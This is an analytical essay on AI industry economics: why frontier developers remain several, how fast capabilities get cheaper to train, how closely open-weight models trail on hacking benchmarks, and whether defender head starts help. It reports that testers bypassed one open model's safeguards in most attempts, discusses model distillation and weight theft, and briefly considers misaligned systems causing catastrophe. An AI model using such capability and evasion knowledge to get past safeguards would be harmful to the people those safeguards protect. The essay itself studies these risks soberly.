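Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted roughly this pattern, with a few leaders and many competitors close behind, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Their main reason was economies of scale. Training a model is expensive, but they expected each later use to be cheap, so the average cost falls as the number of customers grows.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and each customer costs $10 to serve. A company with 10 million customers has an average cost of $110 per customer, and a company with 100 million has an average cost of $20. The smaller company can't match the larger one's prices without losing money.

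Developers also benefit from economies of scope. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a developer can enter a new line of business without training another model. Entrants also have to hire scarce engineers, often from the companies they are trying to catch. Vipra and Korinek argued that these forces push the most advanced part of the market towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected fierce competition behind the frontier, because many more engineers can build a slightly out-of-date model.

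They were right about the crowd, but no monopoly has emerged. OpenAI was the clear leader when they wrote, but it has since lost that position. One reason may be that models now cost more to use, because newer ones work for much longer on each problem. In October, Artificial Analysis found that a typical task on its index cost $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5 at full effort. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. If each customer in the example cost $100 to serve instead of $10, the small company's average cost would be $200 and the large one's $110. The large company would still have an advantage, but it would be much smaller in proportion to total costs.

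The models also have different strengths. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot each led at least one of the nine tests in the October index. Customers who care about different tasks can therefore keep several developers in business, even if one developer has the best model overall.

Vipra and Korinek thought this could change if models learned to improve themselves. Progress would then be fast and continuous, and companies that invested even more early on could keep their lead. METR's findings about Anthropic are some evidence that this could happen. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and its rivals can't get the same benefit, the number of frontier developers could fall even if training became no more expensive.

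### How many companies a market can support

The number of firms that make a product depends on how large the fixed cost is compared with the market, so an expensive product can still have many producers. Cournot's textbook model of competition, from 1838, gives a simple version of this relationship.

Suppose n identical companies sell the same product. Each pays a fixed cost F to develop it and then a cost c for every unit it sells. The price falls as total sales Q rise, following the formula price = a − bQ. Each company chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the others are selling. That output is (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and before paying its fixed cost each company earns

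S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

S stands for the size of the market, and equals four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. New companies enter as long as they can earn back F. Entry stops when S/(n + 1)² = F, so

n = √(S/F) − 1.

Rising fixed cost reduces the number of companies only when it grows faster than the market. If the market is 25 times the fixed cost, it can support four companies. If the fixed cost quadruples and the market stays the same, the ratio drops to 6.25 and n falls to 1.5, so only one company survives. If the market quadruples too, it can still support four.

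Rising cost did not leave fewer frontier developers in 2026. Frontier training costs have been growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, but the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by that factor in the year's first eight months, a pace of more than sixfold a year. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to more than $65 billion in August. If the market grows sixfold in a year while the fixed cost grows 3.5-fold, the ratio of market size to fixed cost rises from 25 to 43, which makes room for a fifth company.

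Revenue is only a rough substitute for S. Two companies earn most of the revenue, and an entrant can't expect an equal share of it, as the identical companies in Cournot's model would. An entrant also has to pay for training before it has any customers, while the leaders can fund training from sales. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic's growth in particular will probably concentrate compute in fewer hands. So a fifth company may not enter even if the market is large enough for five under Cournot's model.

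It was also an exceptional year. If revenue only doubled each year while costs kept growing 3.5-fold, a revenue-to-cost ratio of 25 would fall to 14 after one year and 8 after two. The number of companies in the model would fall from four to two and then to one.

But that scenario probably wouldn't last, because developers choose how much to spend on training. They spend more when the market grows, since a better model wins more customers, and they would have to cut back if revenue fell short. Economists call this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost. If the market doubles and every developer doubles its training budget in response, the ratio of market size to training cost (S/F) stays the same. Both can then grow greatly without changing the number of developers.

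This makes the premise shared by the two arguments weaker than it looks. Training costs are rising largely because several companies are competing to have the best model. High costs help explain why there are only a handful of frontier developers, but each further increase won't necessarily reduce their number. A slump in revenue is more likely to do so, and it would hurt companies that rely on borrowed money before it hurt those with other businesses to support them.

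Those other businesses matter because the break-even rule assumes that AI has to pay for itself. Google and Meta can subsidise it with advertising, and Epoch AI lists cloud computing and advertising among the ways Chinese AI companies make money from their models indirectly.

Governments could go further and pay for models that would never earn back their cost, as they do with fighter aircraft. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so any other government that thinks frontier AI is essential to its security has a reason to consider doing this. If governments paid three quarters of every developer's fixed cost, it would affect the number of companies as much as making the market four times larger. In the earlier example, that would turn a monopoly back into a market of four companies. A government could also reduce the number by merging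 its country's developers into a single national project like the one in Forethought's note.

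## Why a given capability becomes cheaper to train

Training a program to recognise the objects in photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by Pilz, Heim and Brown.

Their model follows the money through two conversions. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations of training compute, and training turns that compute into performance p:

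b = h(i)

p = a(b) = a(h(i))

Here h depends on how much computation a dollar buys, and a is algorithmic efficiency. Performance means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. Practical capabilities, such as writing working code, come with higher performance but are harder to predict.

Chips and methods improve over time, so h and a rise. Reaching a given performance then costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. A given amount of money also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. This second effect helps every developer, including the leader.

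Suppose three developers spend $1 billion, $50 million and $1 million on training, and their budgets never change. A new capability at first requires a $1 billion training run, so only the largest developer has it. After some years of progress, $50 million is enough, and later $1 million is too. By then the largest developer can train a much better model with the same $1 billion, so it is still the first to find new capabilities, whether useful or dangerous.

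The leader's advantage is smaller for some capabilities. Training AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The advantage also shrinks when there is little room left to improve at a task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds little accuracy, and everyone else has caught up.

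### What a billion-dollar capability costs two years later

The usual estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses that rate. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together, these cut the cost of training a fixed capability by a factor of about 4.5 (3 × 1.49) each year, or about 20 over two years. At these rates, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $50 million in two years.

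Over the same two years, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $1 billion to about $12 billion, if spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar would also go 20 times as far, so the same run would cost about $240 billion at today's prices and with today's methods. The $50 million developer could then train what only the leader can train today, but the leader would be outspending it by about 240 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

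The threefold rate is very uncertain. It comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay and led the original estimate, now guesses that the rate is about 10 when post-training is included, and probably between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates a rate of about 6.

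The highest estimates come from picking a test score and tracking the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Across different scores, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold each year and a weighted average of 60-fold. After weighing this against other research, MIRI expected a roughly 20-fold fall the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

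This method is right to measure the fixed-capability cost, but it overstates efficiency gains if the first model to reach a score wasted compute. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and needed far less compute, so a line drawn between them implies that training becomes more than 200 million times as efficient every year. More likely, xAI used its compute inefficiently.

The table shows how much the choice of rate matters for a capability that costs $1 billion to train today. Every row assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year.

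| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (usual estimate) | $50 million | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI, 2025) | $13 million | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess) | $4.5 million | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | $1.1 million | 2 years |

These are final-run costs only.

### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues used their data on 809 models to separate progress that all developers share from the effects of compute and of each developer's own technique. They fitted an equation of this form to the MMLU-Pro scores:

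log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The release-period term measures shared progress. It was 0.69 higher for models released between July 2024 and March 2025 than for those released between October 2022 and September 2023. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so a factor of 7.5 is roughly 3.5 a year, close to the usual estimate. That agreement may be luck, because the data are probably too coarse to give a reliable yearly rate. The term was already 0.70 for models from the months in between, which, taken literally, would mean that the whole field improved quickly and then stopped.

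At the frontier, a factor of 7.5 is small compared with the growth in compute. By the study's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the late period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best of the early period. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's.

Better technique matters much more below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses. The training compute required fell 50-fold between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to that fall. Including models from small developers, it was close to 8,000-fold.

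Part of the 50-fold reduction, though, depended on a larger model that Nvidia had already trained. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down that model and teaching the smaller one to imitate it. The study counts only the compute for the smaller model.

The study has other limits. It relies mainly on one benchmark, and 15 per cent is a low threshold. On hard mathematics problems, shared progress contributed a factor of 11 instead of 7.5. The compute figures for the largest closed models are outsiders' guesses, although the main results hold without them. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They therefore provide little evidence of how fast the best 2026 models' abilities are becoming cheaper to train.

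### Whether small developers get the savings

Pilz, Heim and Brown's basic model assumes that every developer benefits equally from a better method. That may be wrong, because Josephson's tests suggested that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that removed or replaced individual recent improvements in small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but the actual total was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Even with published estimates added for untested methods, the gains explain less than a 100-fold reduction, while the estimate behind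 the usual threefold rate was 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers found much of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs, the older design they replaced, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 implies that transformers needed about 350 times less compute. The other important change, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text, also matters most in big training runs. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the progress that the researchers could account for.

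The usual estimate of a threefold rate may partly reflect larger training runs, in which case the cost of training a fixed capability has been falling more slowly than the rate implies. After developers switched to transformers, their advantage over the old design kept growing as they did larger runs, even in years without new discoveries. In a statistical estimate, that growth can look like a steady stream of new methods. But a follower reproducing one fixed capability gets the saving from transformers only once.

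Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same research to estimate how much more slowly algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. Algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months (a factor of 1.9 a year) instead of every 7. At that rate, the billion-dollar capability would still cost about $125 million after two years, instead of $50 million.

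An experiment with newer methods found even slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of the published training recipes and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, which would leave the cost at about $180 million after two years. Over the whole period, better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. This partly helps small developers, since anyone can download those text collections. But Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from nearly everything.

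All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their figure for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM trend to runs with about 100,000 times the compute of their largest. They also left out post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for caution, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers were doing large runs. If large runs became unaffordable or illegal, researchers might put more effort into finding methods for small ones, and succeed.

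The objection applies more to small followers than to large ones. A company that spends $50 million to reproduce a billion-dollar model is still doing a very large run, so it gets most of the savings that come with scale, while a university group or a gang with a few dozen chips does not. Scale-dependent progress is therefore a reason to expect dangerous capabilities to reach individuals later than the table implies, but a much weaker reason to expect a delay for other companies and governments.

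Secrecy could also slow the spread of new methods. OpenAI described the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown expected new methods to spread mostly through leaks, employees changing jobs and other people having the same idea. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in how much compute developers needed to reach the same score. Microsoft needed about 60 times less than the typical small developer, but it was an outlier, and DeepSeek needed only 2.3 times less.

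Secrets have not lasted long, however. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes using much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth as much compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. It also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Once a company shows that something is possible, its rivals know which research to pursue. They still have to do much of the work themselves. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

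### Getting a capability without paying to train it

Better chips and methods may not be enough to explain how close followers have stayed. By the usual estimates, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level in about ten months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Either methods are improving faster than usually estimated, or followers are also saving compute in ways that leaders can't.

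One way to cut the cost is to train on the outputs of a better model, which is usually called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a model called BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, takes little text by the standards of pre-training. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude.

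Smaller distilled models lose more of the original model's ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. The loss also depends on the test. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 83.9 per cent, compared with R1's 97.3, but on graduate-level science questions it got less than half of R1's score. A developer can therefore make a distilled model look better than it is by choosing tests on which it loses little.

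Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. That seems reasonable, given how much the savings vary between tests. Followers still need to do their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A leader can also deny them access to its best model by keeping it private or selling it only to selected customers, though it would lose some revenue.

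A follower doesn't need to train anything if the developer publishes the weights, but running a very large model still costs money. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes if each is stored as one byte. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 35 of them. At the 2022 price, those chips cost about $1.2 million, which is too much for most individuals but trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Anyone can also rent the chips by the hour.

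How far capabilities spread this way depends on the decisions of a few companies, which can change. Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was backing away from them. Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek published R1. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese organisations releasing open-weight models that are cheap to run and easy to adapt. With so many organisations releasing models, the supply would not end if one of them stopped.

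Renting access to a model also spreads its capabilities, but the developer can still block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. It can't do any of this once it has published the weights.

Theft has the same effect as publication, except that only the thief benefits at first. Pilz, Heim and Brown name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Higher training costs make theft more attractive, because they raise the value of what a thief can take without making it harder to copy. A model the size of K3 would fit on a portable drive however much it cost to train. A thief also gets the leader's current model, not one from seven months ago, and doesn't have to wait for better chips or methods to make training a similar one affordable.

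## How long followers stay behind, and for which dangers the delay matters

AI capabilities eventually reach people who could not have afforded to develop them. Whether this increases the danger depends on the kind of harm.

A threshold danger is a harm that becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level of ability, whoever is ahead. A relative danger is a harm that depends on how far one actor's models are ahead of everyone else's. If everybody got the leader's best model tomorrow, threshold dangers would rise because more people could do the harm, but relative dangers would fall because nobody would have a lead to exploit.

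### Four hard cases

Help with making a pathogen comes closest to a danger that appears once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, since a novice gains little from a model more capable than the task requires. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the harms that may be mostly possible as soon as a model crosses such a level. Even here there is no exact cutoff, because a model that helps one novice in a hundred is less dangerous than one that helps fifty. Governments can also raise the level required, for example by making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

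The danger from AI that finds software flaws depends on how capable attackers' models are, but also heavily on how far ahead defenders are. An old program with a known weakness is at risk from any model good enough to exploit it, even if much better models exist. But if defenders are the first to get a model that can find a flaw, they can fix it before attackers have a model that can find it too.

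Mass persuasion is harder to classify because it looks like a threshold danger, but a lead could matter too. A model that could talk most people into almost anything would be dangerous whoever had it. In an election, a campaign with the only such model might win because of it, while two campaigns with equally persuasive models would partly cancel each other out. Money would also matter even if everyone had the same model, since holding a separate conversation with each of 50 million voters takes a lot of compute.

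Military advantage is mostly relative, as is the advantage that a small group would need to seize power. Fogelson and colleagues use chess programs to show that the value of extra skill depends on the opponent. A program on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing against humans, but it still beats weaker programs. But some military abilities have thresholds. If a model could reliably locate the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, those submarines would lose their protection even if several countries had the model.

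### Why some gaps close and others don't

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the 2025 paper that proposed a "governance window", also gave a mathematical reason to expect followers to catch up. It compared a developer whose training budget stays at $1,000 with one whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year, according to a summary of the research in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026). Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in compute improves its predictions by less, and eventually the gap shrinks.

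Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind that paper, worked out when this result holds. Let both developers start with effective compute C₀. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year, thanks to better chips and methods. The other developer also spends more each year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. If P(C) is the performance that a developer gets from effective compute C, the gap after t years is

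P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

A measure of performance is "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every b > a > 1 and every starting point, and "mighty" otherwise.

Every measure with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100, is meek. More compute never lowers a developer's score, so both developers' scores rise towards the same limit and the gap between them has to disappear.

Measures without a ceiling are nearly all mighty, and the dividing line is the function log log C. Taking the logarithm of each developer's compute gives

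log(bᵗC₀) = t log b + log C₀

log(aᵗC₀) = t log a + log C₀

Over time the starting point matters less, and the ratio of these two quantities approaches log b / log a. A second logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so if P = log log C, the gap settles at log(log b / log a). With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a is about 3.8 and b is about 11.4, so the permanent gap is about 0.6.

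If a measure has no ceiling but grows more slowly than log log C, the gap still closes. If it grows at least that fast, the gap persists, and for faster-growing measures such as log C, the gap widens forever. The proof assumes that the measure's growth doesn't keep speeding up and slowing down. Very few useful measures would grow more slowly than log log C, which rises by only 0.7 when C goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

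### Success rate against task length

The same improvement can look small or large depending on how people measure it. Suppose a task has n steps, a model fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole task. The model succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps.

If the leader fails at 1 per cent of steps and a follower at 2 per cent, the leader completes a ten-step task 90 per cent of the time and the follower 82 per cent. The leader can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time, and the follower tasks of about 34. If the leader's error rate then falls to 0.01 per cent and the follower's to 0.1 per cent, the follower nearly catches up on the ten-step task, completing it 99.0 per cent of the time compared with the leader's 99.9. But the leader can now complete tasks of about 6,900 steps half the time,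 and the follower only about 690.

On real tasks, a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes, so Fogelson and colleagues also used METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They assumed that a developer with a fixed budget follows the frontier's path since GPT-4 at 55 per cent of the speed. The table shows the results of their published formulas.

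| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Time horizon, growing budget | Time horizon, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 1 hour | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 6 | 98% | 80% | 123 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

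On one-hour tasks, the gap in success rate between the leader and followers widens for about three and a half years, to 34 percentage points, before it starts to close. On four-hour tasks, it peaks at 47 points after nearly five years. Catching up can therefore take a decade, and the leader may be pulling away in the meantime. Fogelson and colleagues describe these numbers as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and assume that frontier time horizons double every seven months, about half METR's latest rate.

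The wait can also grow while the gap in scores closes. At 55 per cent of the speed, the fixed-budget developer reaches the leader's two-year level 1.6 years late, and the leader's six-year level almost five years late. For a threshold danger, the wait is what matters, and under these assumptions it gets longer with each higher level, though the developer does eventually reach each one. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that export controls on chips can preserve a lead on measures without a ceiling but only delay a rival on measures that have one.

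Another weakness of the theory is that it assumes everyone shares the same improvements in algorithms. If developers kept theirs secret, followers would take longer to catch up than the theory predicts. It also leaves out contests in which the best model wins everything. If a contract or a battle goes to the better model, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one. Many relative dangers involve contests like this, so converging test scores give little reassurance about them.

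### How far behind open-weight models are

Real followers stay much closer to the leaders than the fixed-budget developer in the table does, because their budgets grow too and they can learn from the leaders' models. The delay is clearest in open-weight models.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the overall frontier by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured how much later open-weight models matched the frontier's scores on its general capabilities index. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

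In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months so far that year. The gap may not have grown since its earlier estimate, because the method had changed. For each day of the year, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If its estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

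General capability indexes may not show how far followers lag in a particular dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking ability separately. It found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

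The two ends of that range come from different tests. One was a set of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require more than ten years' experience in computer security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months before it. The other was a set of simulated company networks, which models had to attack from start to finish. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks. The networks also had no defenders, so these scores don't measure how a model would do against an alert security team.

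The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI's cyber index gives a slightly longer lag. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack from a software flaw. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. But on one benchmark, CyberGym, Z.ai reported a higher score than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, so the model can look level with the frontier on a narrow test but not on a broader one.

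Keeping up became harder for followers in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's June model on three new, better-protected networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the public could download a comparable model about five months after Anthropic's release. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

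Other comparisons fall in the same range. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The same page reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. That lag may be more worrying for a threshold danger, because someone with such a chip doesn't need to rent a data centre.

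Frontier training costs have multiplied over this period, but followers' lag has stayed at a few months and has probably shrunk for hacking. Rising costs might still lengthen the lag if followers ran out of money or lost access to the leaders' outputs.

### The models nobody outside can test

These estimates probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The estimates also leave out models that companies have not released.

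If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September, the measured lag is four months, but the company's real lead was eight. Followers may have unreleased models too, which would reduce the company's lead over them but wouldn't give the public access any sooner.

The months between training a model and announcing it matter most for dangers that come from one company or government being ahead of others, because whoever wanted to exploit that lead could use the model long before announcing it. Misuse by outsiders depends on when they can get a capable model without effective safeguards. Defenders gain nothing from a model that sits unused inside the company that trained it, so they need to be given early access.

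### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

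The head start lasted a little under five months if it ended with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, a much shorter head start of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the capability they had wanted to delay. In their simulated tests, attackers got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its findings call for some caution, but the US government's testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. GLM-5.3 may still have been less capable than Mythos Preview by Epoch AI's index, in which case the defenders had somewhat longer.

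Fixing flaws proved harder than finding them. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, reviewed figures from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the scan had found 1,587 genuine, serious flaws. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about roughly 530 of them, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes that quickly. At the average pace of those first six and a half weeks, fixing all 1,587 would have taken more than two and a half years. The maintainers may well have got faster, but five months was clearly a tight deadline.

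After developers fix a flaw, the fix still has to reach every user, and publishing it can show attackers where the weakness was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit the interval between publication and installation in a widely used web browser. A head start is therefore worth more to a company that updates its customers' software automatically within days than to a hospital that updates its machines once a year.

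The commentator Tom Uren was right that defenders had to prepare for attackers with tools similar to Mythos, whatever Anthropic did with its own model. But Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, also argues that freely available models had closed the gap by June, so restricting Mythos was already pointless. This seems to have been premature, since AISI's measurements a few weeks later showed GLM-5.2 still 4 to 7 months behind.

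Some people called October's wave of critical flaw disclosures "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on security teams partly as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. Lambert also expects the number of reported flaws to take a long time to level off. It's hard to tell from these disclosures whether the head start succeeded. Defenders who search harder will report more flaws even if attackers are doing no more damage, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

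### When there is no defence to prepare

A head start reduces harm only if defenders can make use of it. If attackers get a capable model five months after defenders do, a system that takes nine months to protect is exposed for four months, while one that takes three months may never be exposed. If no defence exists, the delay only postpones the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme version of that last case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A real nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines an "easy nukes" world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people among billions would, and nothing could protect the cities from them.

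Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation on this scale extremely likely, unless civilisation becomes much better at preventing it. Prevention would require policing thorough enough to stop nearly every individual who tried, or global governance strong enough to stop states. A few months' warning would be far too little time to build either. The thought experiment shows that "release it to defenders first" can't be a general answer to threshold dangers, though it doesn't show that AI will produce anything like easy nukes.

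Pathogens probably fall in between. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection help, but developing and distributing them takes longer than releasing a software update. A delay of five months would help, but a country that started preparing only when the frontier model appeared would probably not be ready in time. The falling cost of reaching a given level of capability also limits how long the delay can last.

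People who worry about losing control of AI disagree about which case applies to that danger. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if one misaligned system (one whose aims differ from its developers') is enough for catastrophe, the world is only as safe as the worst-behaved capable model that anyone runs. Spreading capabilities widely would then be alarming. If many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, the average behaviour of all systems would matter more, and having many might offer protection.

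## Whether fewer developers take fewer risks

If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, every extra developer able to build one adds to the danger. Suppose that each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The world escapes only if all of them avoid it, so with n developers the risk is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 4.9 per cent for five developers and 63 per cent for a hundred. Going from a hundred developers to five removes more than nine tenths of the risk, but going from five to two removes only about three percentage points. (For a catastrophe that happens only if every system fails, extra developers help.)

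### When many people can build a dangerous system

In 2020 Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thought this most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on compute, if individuals get access to much more compute, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long.

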